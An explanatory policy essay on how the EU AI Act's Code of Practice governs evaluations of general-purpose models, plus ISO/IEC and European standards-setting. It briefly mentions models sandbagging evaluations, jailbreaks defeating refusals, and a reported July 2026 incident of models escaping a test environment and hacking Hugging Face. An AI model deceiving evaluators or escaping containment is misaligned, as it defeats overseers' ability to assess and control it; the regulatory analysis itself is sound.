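The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is backed by law, whereas NIST and the International Network can only advise evaluators. Article 55 of the AI Act requires companies to evaluate general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category for the most capable models that is defined partly by the amount of computation used in training. Companies must use "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", but few standardised protocols existed when the Code appeared in July 2025. The Code's Safety and Security chapter describes what an adequate evaluation involves, with most of the detail in its Appendix 3.

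### How a voluntary text acquired legal weight

A company that signs the Code can show that it complies with the Act by following the Code. The Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, have accepted the Code as adequate for this purpose, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Commission lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta is not on the list. Companies that don't sign have to prove compliance in some other way. Even for signatories, following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

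The Act's duties for these models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*). Since August 2, 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself and request access to them (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Commission can also restrict access to a model and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

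*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out a procedure in ten commitments, and evaluation is one step in it. A company first identifies the systemic risks of its model. It must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each risk it identifies, the company describes how the harm could come about, evaluates the model, estimates the risk and decides whether it is acceptable. Quick automated tests during development don't have to follow Appendix 3, but the full assessment before release does.

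The Code allows many methods, including question sets, red teaming and human uplift studies, and requires some open-ended testing to look for unexpected behaviour. It is much broader than the Network's guide, which covers only automated tests.

### Appendix 3 applied to one model

Suppose a company is about to release a model and needs to find out whether criminals could use it to break into computer networks.

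Appendix 3.1 requires "high scientific and technical rigour", which the glossary divides into internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. For internal validity, the results must be as accurate as science allows within the test setting. The glossary lists ways to show this, such as using enough tasks, keeping test items out of the training data, repeating the evaluation under different conditions and reading the transcripts. The company could choose several of these for its hacking test, but the list is illustrative, so the Code does not require, for example, a margin of error or a minimum number of tasks.

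The company may show external validity by documenting how the test environment differs from the real world. This helps readers judge the result, but it doesn't make the test more realistic. For example, if the practice network has no security staff watching for intruders, the company can describe that difference fully and still not know how well the model would do at attacking a bank's network.

Reproducing a result with the same code and conditions is easier than getting independent evaluators to agree. In the first joint test, the American and British reading scores differed by more than nine points, yet each could have been reproducible in the Code's sense.

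Construct validity is not among the three qualities. External validity covers part of it, since a test of the wrong skill would be a poor proxy for the danger. But Appendix 3 contains no instruction to define a skill such as "hacking ability" in writing and check that the tasks measure it. NIST's draft begins with that step.

#### Elicitation and safeguards

Appendix 3.2 requires "at least state-of-the-art" elicitation. The company has to minimise the risk that it fails to bring out what the model can do, and the risk that the model deceives it, for example by deliberately doing badly on the test (*sandbagging*). The Code suggests adjusting the model's computing power, tools and prompts, and training it further.

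The appendix also sets two minimums. The company must match the elicitation skills of the people likely to misuse the model, and it must match the way customers are expected to use it. If criminals would give the model hacking software and let it run all night, the company has to test it that way too. This is more sensible than requiring a fixed number of tokens or attempts, which might suit one model and not the next. However, the company writes the misuse scenario, so a weak test will meet the requirement if the company imagines a lone amateur when the real threat is a well-funded gang.

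Under Appendix 3.3, the more a company's safety case relies on safeguards, the more thoroughly the company must test them. Safeguards matter little, for example, if the company argues that its model can't hack at all. If it argues that the model can hack but refuses to, it must check whether the refusals survive jailbreaking and further training by an attacker. The company must also consider whether its safeguards are likely to become less effective over time.

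#### People, access and time

Under Appendix 3.4, evaluation teams need both technical skill and knowledge of the risk. The Code gives three indications of this: having a PhD, recognised publications or equivalent experience; having developed a published evaluation method that is peer-reviewed or widely used; or having worked in a relevant field for three years. An experienced network security specialist could qualify without a degree.

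The team also needs adequate access to the model, including, where appropriate, its internal calculations, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. That version matters for the hacking test because refusals can hide what the model is able to do. The team must also have enough computing power, staff and engineering support to find software faults that lower the scores.

Appendix 3 gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate time, for most risks and methods, to design or adapt an evaluation, debug it, run it and analyse the results. The chapter cites no evidence for this figure. It would be hard to show by experiment that 20 days is right and 15 is wrong, and the time needed surely differs between a set of multiple-choice questions and a study of novices in a laboratory. The Code also gives 20 business days as an example of how long to advertise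 for external evaluators, which suggests that the figure is a convenient round number. It is still useful as a convention, because a company that gives its testers three days before a launch now has to explain why.

#### External evaluators

Appendix 3.5 requires evaluations by independent outsiders as well as the company's own. The outsiders need expertise in the risk, proper information security and a willingness to protect commercial secrets. "Independent" means that they do not depend on the company financially, operationally or through its management. The definition doesn't settle whether a fee for the test counts as financial dependence.

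A company does not need external evaluators in two cases. The first is when its model is "similarly safe or safer" than an existing one. The second is when it searched early and could not find anyone qualified, but it then has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. If few qualified evaluators exist, the second exemption could apply often.

The company reports all this to the AI Office in a Model Report, normally by the time it puts the model on the market. The report includes any available reports by external evaluators and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The code thus requires what CAISI calls an emerging practice, releasing transcripts, though companies only have to give them to the regulator. Five samples can easily miss a common fault. In the July 2025 joint test, a keyword search found signs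 of faults in 13% of one model's failed attempts. If a fault affected 13% of all attempts, five random samples would miss it about half the time (0.87⁵). The AI Office can ask for more only if it has a reason to be suspicious.

### The "similarly safe or safer" route

This exemption saves companies from repeating expensive tests on a model that adds no new danger. For each systemic risk, the company compares the new model with a "safe reference model". The reference model must have been on the market before the Code appeared or have gone through the full assessment. The company must also know enough about the reference model and have no good reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

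The new model must meet three conditions. The company must not foresee any materially different route to harm. It must not know of differences, for instance in design or safeguards, that could materially increase the risk. The new model must also score at or below the reference model, "within a negligible margin of error", on every relevant "light-weight" benchmark.

A company with such a model doesn't need external evaluation before release and doesn't have to give outside researchers free access to the model afterward. If the model qualifies for every identified risk, the company also doesn't have to update the Model Report every six months, as it otherwise would for its most capable models.

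Sampling error makes the benchmark condition hard to apply. Suppose the company uses three hacking benchmarks with 200 tasks each, and the reference model solves about 70% of the tasks on each. With one attempt per task and independent results, the 95% margin on the difference between two models is about nine points, which is not negligible. If the company reads the rule strictly and allows the new model no lead, a model exactly as good as the reference model will pass all three benchmarks about one time in seven. If it ignores any lead of up to nine points, a model that is really five points better on all three will pass more than half the time.

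The Code requires companies to add "a sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement errors, which favours the strict reading, but does not specify how wide. It also allows them to disregard minor gains in capability that do not materially increase the risk. Larger benchmarks would narrow the margin of error but make the tests less light-weight.

A saturated benchmark causes a different problem. If both models solve nearly every task, their scores will be about the same even if one model is far more dangerous. The requirement to use state-of-the-art benchmarks should prevent this, provided that someone checks whether the benchmarks meet it.

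Small increases in capability could also add up. A model released through this route can apparently serve as the reference for the next one, as long as it went through the rest of the assessment and the AI Office received its report. Three releases, each slightly more capable than the last, could avoid external evaluation even though the third differs materially from the first. The condition about known differences gives some protection, but a company that tests less will know of fewer differences.

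A company's most powerful new model will seldom qualify for the exemption, because it normally scores higher than its predecessors. Smaller models and minor updates are more likely to qualify.

### Whose agreement do the definitions rely on?

Much of the chapter depends on a few terms in its glossary:

| Term | Meaning in the Code | Whose judgement it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Best practice | The methods that providers of systemic-risk models accept as best for assessing and reducing the risks | The regulated companies |
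| State of the art | The leading edge of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice | Nobody in particular |
| Appropriate | Suitable and necessary for the purpose, whether by best practice, the state of the art or something newer | Nobody in particular |

The Code defines "best practice" as what is "accepted amongst providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Academics, independent evaluators and the public have no part in that acceptance, so it is not a scientific or stakeholder consensus. A handful of companies could change best practice by changing what they accept. Their view has value because they know these models better than anyone, but they also pay for the tests and lose money when a test delays a product.

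Samwald and colleagues limit the companies' influence by usually requiring more than best practice. Evaluations, elicitation and the testing of safeguards must all be "at least state-of-the-art". The glossary defines the state of the art as lying beyond best practice, so it includes methods that the companies have not yet generally accepted. The Code doesn't name anyone to decide which methods qualify. If research groups disagree about whether a new elicitation method is reliable, the company and the AI Office could each find experts to support their position.

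Because the Code ties the requirement to the state of the art, the duty changes when researchers find a better way to detect sandbagging, without anyone rewriting the Code. But this also makes the requirement hard to reconcile with the Act's word "standardised". A standardised protocol is one that people have settled on, whereas the Code's state of the art has moved past what companies have settled on. A company that follows an established protocol exactly may therefore be behind the state of the art, but if it uses the newest method, it may have no standard to cite.

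CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter a "minimum standard of practice" that may shape expectations elsewhere. It is unusual for a minimum standard to require every signatory to be at the frontier, though the introduction allows a less advanced method if it can conclusively rule out the risk. The introduction also acknowledges that finding the most effective safety methods "remains an evolving challenge".

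Someone will have to decide which methods are good enough. Companies must keep written justifications for the best-practice, state-of-the-art or newer methods they rely on, and the AI Office can ask to see those justifications. The signatories have also set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the Code consistently. If the taskforce agrees on what counts as state-of-the-art elicitation, the result will be an administrative convention between the companies and the regulator. It may be a good one, but it would not show that researchers agree.

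### How the text was made

Chairs and vice-chairs chosen by the AI Office for their expertise drafted the code, with input from hundreds of people in industry, academia and civil society, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Nine of them, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, wrote the Safety and Security chapter. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, they describe themselves as independent experts whom the Commission had appointed nine months earlier. The code is closer to expert judgement after consultation than to the consensus that a standards body seeks.

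The text became shorter and less specific during drafting. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) had 16 commitments for systemic-risk models, while the final chapter has ten. The third draft also had no key performance indicators, measurable targets for judging whether a company has met a commitment. The drafters told readers not to expect any in the final version and strengthened the reporting duties instead. An indicator for internal validity might have required, for example, a 95% margin of error on every score. Without indicators, the AI Office has to judge each company's explanation on its merits, which suits a young science but demands more expertise from the regulator.

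In comments on the drafts, industry representatives argued that external testing should be voluntary because the Act allows internal or external testing, and that the rules on staff credentials were too detailed. They also objected to the time, support and access that companies would have to give outsiders, which they said went far beyond current norms. The final text treats the credentials as indications and replaces fixed demands with words such as "adequate", but it still requires external evaluation unless a model qualifies for an exemption.

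These objections are also evidence that in 2025 the companies did not yet do what the drafts required. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared what eight companies reported about elicitation with Appendix 3.2. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, looked for the techniques that the Code names as examples. It found some of them, including flexible token limits in cyber tests and pass@5 results in weapons-related ones. Pass@5 counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds, so it suits a risk where an attacker needs to succeed only once.

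Such a comparison covers only what companies chose to publish, and they may do more than they report. Four of the eight companies (Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba) are not on the Commission's list of signatories, so the Code does not bind them. The Act still applies to any systemic-risk model they offer in the EU.

### Proposals for filling the gaps

The Code leaves two practical questions largely open: what a rigorous evaluation looks like in detail, and how much access is "adequate".

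In 2025, Paskov and three colleagues at the RAND Corporation published *Preliminary Suggestions for Rigorous GPAI Model Evaluations*. It collects practices that may improve internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, the same three qualities that the Code requires. The practices are arranged by stage, from designing a test to documenting it, with separate advice for benchmarks and human uplift studies. Many come from other fields, such as statistics, psychology and economics. An evaluator of the hacking model would find much more practical guidance here than in the glossary, but RAND's suggestions have no official status.

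On access, Charnock and colleagues proposed a taxonomy in 2026, in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They separate access to the model, information about it and the time available, and then define three levels:

- *AL1*: evaluators can send the model inputs and read its outputs, and they receive minimal information about it.
- *AL2*: they get partial access to its workings and substantial information.
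- *AL3*: they get full access to its workings and comprehensive information.

With these labels, a company could no longer use the same words for a few days of ordinary chat access and a month of inspecting the model's internals. The labels do not specify which level of access a given risk requires. More access can reveal abilities that evaluators would otherwise miss, but it also gives more people a chance to leak or steal the model, so choosing a level involves weighing security against better testing as well as answering a scientific question.

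### The first months of enforcement

Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, 2026, and that companies with systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported the news on August 26, so the date of August 29 given on some websites cannot be right.

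Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how much access developers give to external evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations and how they monitor models after release. She did not name the companies. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright, so reports that it had contacted "dozens" of firms don't show how many had to explain their evaluations.

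Answers to such questions can show whether a company hired external evaluators and what it let them do. To judge the quality of an evaluation, the AI Office would have to study the method closely or repeat the test. In July, its evaluation unit had 36 staff, according to Stan. Suppose five people needed 20 business days for each of the four specified risks. One model would then take 400 person-days, so 36 people who did nothing else could test about 20 models a year, but they also have to read reports, follow up incidents and question companies. Eight think tanks have called for 160 staff by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026).

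Several organisations also complained in an open letter to EU leaders that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims, including evaluation results. The AI Office has some experience of this work, since it ran cybersecurity tests with the British and Australian institutes in 2025.

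The first serious case began in July 2026, when OpenAI models broke out of a test environment during an evaluation and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Commission has since questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety incidents. Uuk reports that it asked how many there were, where they affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) notes doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape during testing.

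Appendix 3 would have been of limited help, because it mostly concerns the accuracy of a test and mentions security only in connection with the extra access that testers receive. Appendix 4 lists isolated environments for models among the measures to prevent a model from copying itself out of the company's systems. Yet following the rules on elicitation more closely, by removing safeguards and adding tools, may make the model being tested more dangerous.

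The European Commission has begun to publish studies that could guide enforcement, but none yet on the parts of the Code that matter most to evaluators. Its *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), from October, interprets the commitment on who inside a company is responsible for managing risk. It combines legal analysis with practices from other safety-critical industries and ends with a checklist. A similar study of Appendix 3 could clarify what "adequate access" means in law.

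The earlier *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) includes a measurement method for a different purpose, which is to decide whether a model is capable enough to count as a systemic risk. The method combines benchmark scores into one number, with weights from principal component analysis, a statistical technique that finds the combination of scores that varies most across models. The regulator then compares that number with a threshold based on a reference model, which it chooses on legal, policy and risk grounds rather than statistical ones.

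## Whose agreement does an ISO/IEC or European standard record?

The AI Act calls for companies to use "standardised protocols", which are written by standards bodies such as ISO, IEC, CEN and CENELEC. All four work by consensus among stakeholders, which is different from scientific consensus.

### The 42119 series

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025), published in November 2025 as part of the 42119 series on AI testing, applies the existing ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 software testing standards to AI. Anyone who claims to follow it must also meet requirements from the 29119 volumes on test processes and documentation.

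The method is "risk-based", which means testers first list what could go wrong and then choose tests to match. The shoe shop might worry that its refund agent learned from old cases that staff had labelled wrongly, so it would test the quality of its data. It might also worry about *concept drift*, a fall in performance as the input data change over time, for example when the shop starts selling ski boots and customers ask new kinds of questions. Part 2 would give the shop a catalogue of tests, whereas NIST's AI 800-2 would explain how to run one kind of test. A note in the glossary also warns that *ground truth*, the answer a tester treats as correct, may not match the real world, as with the faulty answer keys in τ-bench.

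Two further parts deal more directly with the models that governments test. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7* will give guidance on planning, running and reporting red teaming for all types of AI system. Part 8 will cover the use of both red teaming and benchmarks to test systems that answer text with text. The proposal for it, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8*, describes current methods as "fragmented" and promises more consistent and comparable results. It also rules out specific figures such as a minimum number of prompts. That avoids arbitrary numbers like the Network's 70 to 80%, but two laboratories could both follow Part 8 and still run tests too different to compare.

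| Part | Subject | Type of document | Latest recorded stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Overview of testing AI systems | Technical specification | Published in November 2025 |
| 7 | Red teaming | Planned technical specification | Registered as a project in April 2025; still an approved work item in August 2026 |
| 8 | Generative text systems | Planned technical specification | Approved work item in June 2026, with a working group's draft |

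Several reports have described Part 8 as more than a planned technical specification. Singapore promoted it in April 2026, when it hosted a meeting of SC 42, the ISO/IEC subcommittee on AI. Enterprise Singapore's press release *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) calls it both a "new proposed standard" and a "new international standard". IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026) and VietnamPlus' *Singapore pioneers standardisation of generative AI testing* describe the proposal as the first international standard of its kind. *Singapore Puts Forward New International Standard of Testing for Generative AI Systems*, by the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia, gives the correct designation, "AWI TS", but still calls it an international standard. AWI stands for "approved work item", which means that the members have agreed to write the document.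 When they finish, it will be a technical specification (TS).

ISO's catalogue makes it easy to mistake a technical specification (TS) for a standard. The entry for Part 2 gives its status as "International Standard published", although ISO/IEC classify the document as a TS on the same page. Calling a TS a standard hides the fact that the members have not yet agreed on a full standard.

### From proposal to publication

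The steps Part 2 went through show whose agreement a TS needs. Countries take part in SC 42 through their national standards bodies. Under the ISO/IEC Directives (2026), a body can join as a *P-member*, which must vote and contribute, or as an *O-member*, which can comment and attend meetings. A new project needs the support of two-thirds of the P-members that vote. Four or five of them, depending on the committee's size, must also promise to take an active part.

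A working group then writes the text. For Part 2, this was a joint group of SC 42 and SC 7, the subcommittee on software engineering. National bodies appoint most of the experts in such a group, but the experts act in a personal capacity and don't represent their countries. The group works by consensus and sends its draft to the national bodies for comment.

The final ballot on Part 2 ran from June 9 to August 4, 2025, according to the draft that ISO/IEC circulated. The day after the ballot closed, ISO/IEC moved the document to the publication stage. The published introduction differs from the draft's only in minor wording, so the voters were mainly accepting a text that others had already negotiated.

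A TS passes if two-thirds of the P-members that vote are in favour. For a full International Standard, every national body may vote, whether or not it belongs to the committee, and the vote lasts 12 weeks. According to ISO's handbook for its committees (ISO, 2020), two-thirds of the P-members must be in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes may be negative. Abstentions don't count in either case.

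Suppose a committee has 36 P-members and nobody else votes. The smallest number of votes in favour that will pass each document is then:

| Members that abstain | Technical specification | Full standard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 27 |
| 12 | 16 | 18 |
| 18 | 12 | 14 |

A Technical Specification (TS) could pass with 12 members against it, or with the support of only a third of the committee if half abstained. These are extreme cases, and many drafts pass comfortably. But readers can't tell from publication alone whether the vote was narrow or unanimous.

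The working group's experts may know the text best, but they have no vote of their own in the ballot. Neither do the chair or the *liaison organisations*, which are outside groups, such as professional societies, that follow the work. Each national body decides its position in its own country, and under the Directives it should take account of "all relevant interests" there.

While a ballot is open, members may not formally discuss the document in official meetings or circulate their positions through the official online tools. This rule makes their votes more informative and resembles blind reporting in an interlaboratory comparison. However, members have usually exchanged comments on earlier drafts, so their votes are less independent than the laboratories' measurements.

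### What ISO and IEC mean by consensus

ISO/IEC Guide 2, which defines the vocabulary of standards work, describes consensus as general agreement marked by "the absence of sustained opposition to substantial issues" from "any important part of the concerned interests". Consensus doesn't have to be unanimous, but the process must try to take everyone's views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments.

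Under this definition, someone must decide which interests are important and which objections are sustained. The Directives give that task to the committee's leadership, case by case. Opponents have a right to be heard but no veto, and the committee must address their objections but need not resolve them. ISO/IEC warn against assuming that a liaison organisation's refusal to back a document amounts to sustained opposition. The concept of sustained opposition doesn't apply to the national ballots, because they have their own thresholds.

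Consensus under this definition does not depend on why people agree. The committee has consensus whether an expert stops objecting because the evidence persuaded her, because she won a concession on another clause, or because her employer would no longer pay for her to attend.

Suppose a draft requires evaluators to run every test item ten times. An expert from a small company wants three runs to save money, while a statistician argues that the right number depends on how much the results vary. They settle on "an appropriate number of runs", and nobody objects. This is consensus as Guide 2 defines it, even though they haven't agreed on how many runs a test needs.

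Wording of this kind can still be useful, because it makes evaluators think about repetition without imposing a bad number on everyone. But readers shouldn't take it as a finding about repeated runs.

### "Stop 29119"

In August 2014, the International Society for Software Testing, a group of professional software testers, launched a petition called "Stop 29119" against the standards that Part 2 now builds on. ISO, IEC and the engineering association IEEE had published the first three parts of 29119 the year before. The petition asked ISO to withdraw those parts and suspend work on the next two. The petitioners cited Guide 2's definition of consensus and argued that there was none, because of sustained opposition to the content from many professional testers.

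Many of the critics belonged to the "context-driven" school of testing, which holds that good practice depends on the project and on the tester's skill. They thought 29119 put too much weight on processes and paperwork, and that a team following it might spend its time writing test plans instead of looking for faults. They also feared that buyers would write the standard into contracts, forcing testers who disagreed with it to comply or lose work. James Christie, a consultant whose conference talk that month helped start the campaign, asked whether such standards promoted quality or restricted competition.

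Stuart Reid replied for the working group, which he led. He pointed out that testers could have joined through their national bodies, that experts from many countries had worked on the drafts for years, and that the national bodies had approved the result under ISO's rules. Nobody had to use the standard, and a team could adapt its documentation to a small or fast-moving project. ISO didn't withdraw the published parts, and the fourth and fifth followed in 2015 and 2016.

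Reid had a good procedural argument. ISO asks whether opposition persists among the interests a committee recognises, and most of the petitioners had not joined the committee. A petition also can't show how many of the world's testers agree with it, since only people who care strongly will sign.

The critics nevertheless exposed a weakness in the definition. People who think a subject is unsuitable for standardisation are unlikely to spend years on a committee standardising it. The committee will therefore consist mostly of people who favour a standard, and its agreement will partly reflect who joined. The opportunity to participate doesn't remove that bias, particularly when the work is unpaid.

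The dispute was about who had agreed to 29119, so neither the petition nor the reply settled whether the standard improves testing, and even a clear win for either side would not have done so. A study could have tested this by giving some teams the standard, letting others work in their own way, and comparing how many serious faults each group found.

The dispute over 29119 also applies to Part 2, because a company that adopts Part 2 also adopts a view of good testing that a visible part of the profession rejected. SC 42 and SC 7 could still reasonably start from 29119, since an AI system is also software and a tester needs to plan and record the work.

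### When agreement is a sign of knowledge

Philosophers have tried to work out when an outsider can treat experts' agreement as evidence that they are right. The most useful account here is *When Is Consensus Knowledge Based?* (2013) by Boaz Miller, a philosopher and not the Miller who wrote about error bars. He argues that agreement indicates knowledge when knowledge is the best explanation for it. To establish that, one has to rule out other explanations, such as a shared bias or a lucky guess. He proposes three conditions:

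- *Shared standards*: the experts use the same concepts and the same standards of evidence. Otherwise they may accept the same sentence while meaning different things by it.
- *Converging evidence*: several different kinds of evidence appear to support the conclusion, so one flawed method is unlikely to account for the agreement.
- *Social diversity*: the experts come from different backgrounds, so a common interest or prejudice is unlikely to account for it.

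The agreement that smoking causes lung cancer meets all three. Studies of patients, experiments on animals and the chemistry of tobacco smoke all support this conclusion, and researchers with different funders in many countries accept it.

Aviezer Tucker, another philosopher, had earlier proposed a similar test, in which the group must be large, varied and free from coercion. John Beatty warned that a group can appear unanimous in public while its members disagree in private, as he said American geneticists did in the 1950s over the hazards of radiation. Members may let a joint statement stand because they think a single position will be more useful to the public than an open argument.

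The 42119 series partly meets the condition of shared standards. ISO and IEC have put considerable work into common concepts, and 23 of the first 25 definitions in Part 2 come from their earlier documents. But it is easier to agree on vocabulary than on standards of evidence. A national body has to give technical reasons for voting against a draft, but doesn't have to explain a vote in favour. One country may support a clause on red teaming because its laboratories found serious faults that way, and another because its companies want a certificate that foreign customers will recognise.

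For converging evidence, the proposal for Part 8 mostly cites demand and common practice. It notes that model developers are asking for standardisation and that companies, governments and academics already use red teaming. Its examples include the joint tests of November 2024 and February 2025 and two software tools, Moonshot and Inspect. These sources are less independent than they look because Singapore, which proposed Part 8, had also taken part in the first joint test and helped to lead the second, and Moonshot is a Singaporean tool. Widespread use is not evidence that a method works, and the same applies to the "existing" practices that NIST asked about.

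The joint tests did produce evidence on some points. In 2024, for example, they showed that the code used to extract a model's answer can change the model's score by several points. If Part 8 tells evaluators to check that code, the experiment will support the rule, and the committee's vote will add no further evidence.

SC 42 does best on diversity, at least by nationality. According to IDM, more than 35 national bodies and 250 experts attended the April meeting, including some from the United States and China, which have competing interests in AI. A rule that both countries accept is unlikely to serve only one of them. But experts from different countries can share an interest. Staff of one multinational company can join through several national bodies, and most people on a testing committee have some reason to want more testing.

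ISO approval is therefore only weak evidence that a practice works. It does show that enough national bodies found the text acceptable and that a working group had to answer objections. This process screens out some bad ideas, such as a rule that engineers in half the countries could not carry out.

### Who sits on the European committee?

European harmonised standards matter more to companies than the 42119 series because complying with them gives a presumption of conformity. CEN and CENELEC created a joint committee, JTC 21, in June 2021 to write AI standards. The Commission asked it to cover the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including data quality, accuracy, robustness and quality management.

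In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. The group argued that a few large companies dominated the work and that the public couldn't find out whom the experts worked for. It wanted the Commission to publish experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, and open the minutes and working documents to the public. It also asked for a better balance of interests.

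The European Commission replied in February 2026 that it had no official statistics on membership. It cited a questionnaire that the committee's own inclusiveness group had launched in March 2025. The results showed that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts.

That doesn't settle the argument about corporate weight. The Commission didn't say how many experts had answered the questionnaire, and the results are on a platform that requires a login. The "independents" could include consultants whose clients are technology companies. The platform shows only the national body that appointed each expert, even to the Commission. Influence also depends on more than numbers, because a company that pays three people to work on drafts full time can shape a text more than ten volunteers who attend occasional meetings.

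Groups outside large companies hold some important positions. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) leads the inclusiveness group, and the consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group. The EU pays for part of their work, with average annual grants of €1.37 million for ANEC and €366,000 for ETUC that cover all their standards work, not only AI. An evaluation cited in the Commission's reply found that such groups still struggle with the length of the process, the cost and a lack of specialist skills.

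The Commission also defended the companies' role, arguing that turning a legal duty into a technical requirement takes industrial expertise and that companies will be the main users of the result. The Commission's own expert groups require members to declare that they have no conflict of interest. If JTC 21 did the same, it would lose everyone who works for an AI provider.

### Closed documents and the Ombudsman's decision

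CEN and CENELEC's rules restrict working documents to the bodies that take part. Even ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) warns that all ongoing projects are confidential and refers readers to their national standards body for details. The European Ombudsman noted when opening the inquiry in September 2025 that the Commission had told Corporate Europe Observatory it couldn't publish the minutes because of data protection and copyright.

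The legal argument is about when a standard becomes law. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that harmonised standards form part of EU law, and in 2024 that the public has an overriding interest in access to them. The Commission argues that these rulings apply only once the Official Journal has cited a standard. It says that drafts and minutes have no legal effect, and that publishing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. In April 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), a letter to the Commission's president, pointed out that the Court had taken no position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants.

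Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, closed the inquiry on November 25, 2026 without finding maladministration. According to *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026), she accepted that the Commission holds the standards bodies accountable, reviews the substance of their standards and is working to involve civil society more. She also encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency and made a series of suggestions. The headline of the announcement two days later, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026), mentions that request but not the finding of no maladministration.

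In February 2025, about a dozen Commission officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of detail, their structure and how they fitted together. The Commission's checklist covers whether a standard agrees with the law, whether it leaves room for arbitrary choices and whether its tests are reproducible and appropriate for showing compliance. But the Commission says it may not interfere with the technical content if the legal conditions are met. Its approval is therefore mainly a judgement that a standard does what the law requires, and does not show whether researchers would endorse each method.

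### The first harmonised standard

On October 19, 2026, the Commission announced that the Official Journal had cited EN 18286:2026, as Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports. The standard covers quality management for providers of high-risk AI systems and supports Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers to have, among other things, written procedures for testing a system before, during and after development. A quality-management standard can help a company assign responsibility for those tests and keep records of them, but it doesn't establish which test would show that a system for screening job applicants, for example, is accurate.

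The European Commission judged the existing international standard on managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, unsuitable for Article 17 of the AI Act because of basic differences in the purpose of the management systems and the meaning of "risk". ISO's management standards generally treat risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, whereas the AI Act defines it by the probability and severity of harm. A recruitment company could manage the risk to its profits well and still reject qualified applicants unfairly. Both documents came out of consensus procedures, so what members agree on about managing risk depends on whose risk they have in mind.

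Delays have also put pressure on the drafting procedure. In October 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC told JTC 21 to form a small group of "already-active experts" to finish six of the most delayed drafts, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). At the committee's Copenhagen meeting the next month, the Commission stressed that the overdue standards were urgent (CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*). A small group of experienced people can finish a text faster, but newcomers and organisations with few staff will find it harder to influence what the text says.

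### Knowledge that researchers lack

Defenders of stakeholder consensus can reply that it was never meant to imitate science. People who use a system or live with its decisions often know things about a test that researchers don't. Steven Epstein's *The Construction of Lay Expertise* (1995) describes how American AIDS activists in the 1980s learned how clinical trials worked and criticised the strict rules on who could take part and which other medicines they could use. Desperate patients secretly broke these rules, which spoiled the data. The activists persuaded some researchers that trials with broader entry rules would be fairer and produce results that applied better to real patients.

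In AI testing, too, the National Fair Housing Alliance knew which kinds of bias to look for because it deals with housing discrimination. 5Rights, which works on children's rights, and Equinet, a network of equality bodies, are active in the JTC 21 committee. Companies also belong on the committee because their engineers know which tests will fail on a working product.

Such knowledge improves a method only if it can change the text. Helen Longino, a philosopher of science, argues that criticism makes a community more objective when there are public places for it, the community responds to it, and people share standards for judging it. Comment rounds provide a place for criticism, and working groups have to respond to it. Outsiders can comment on a European draft during its public enquiry, but they can't see the earlier discussions, so they may not know which alternatives the committee rejected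 or why.

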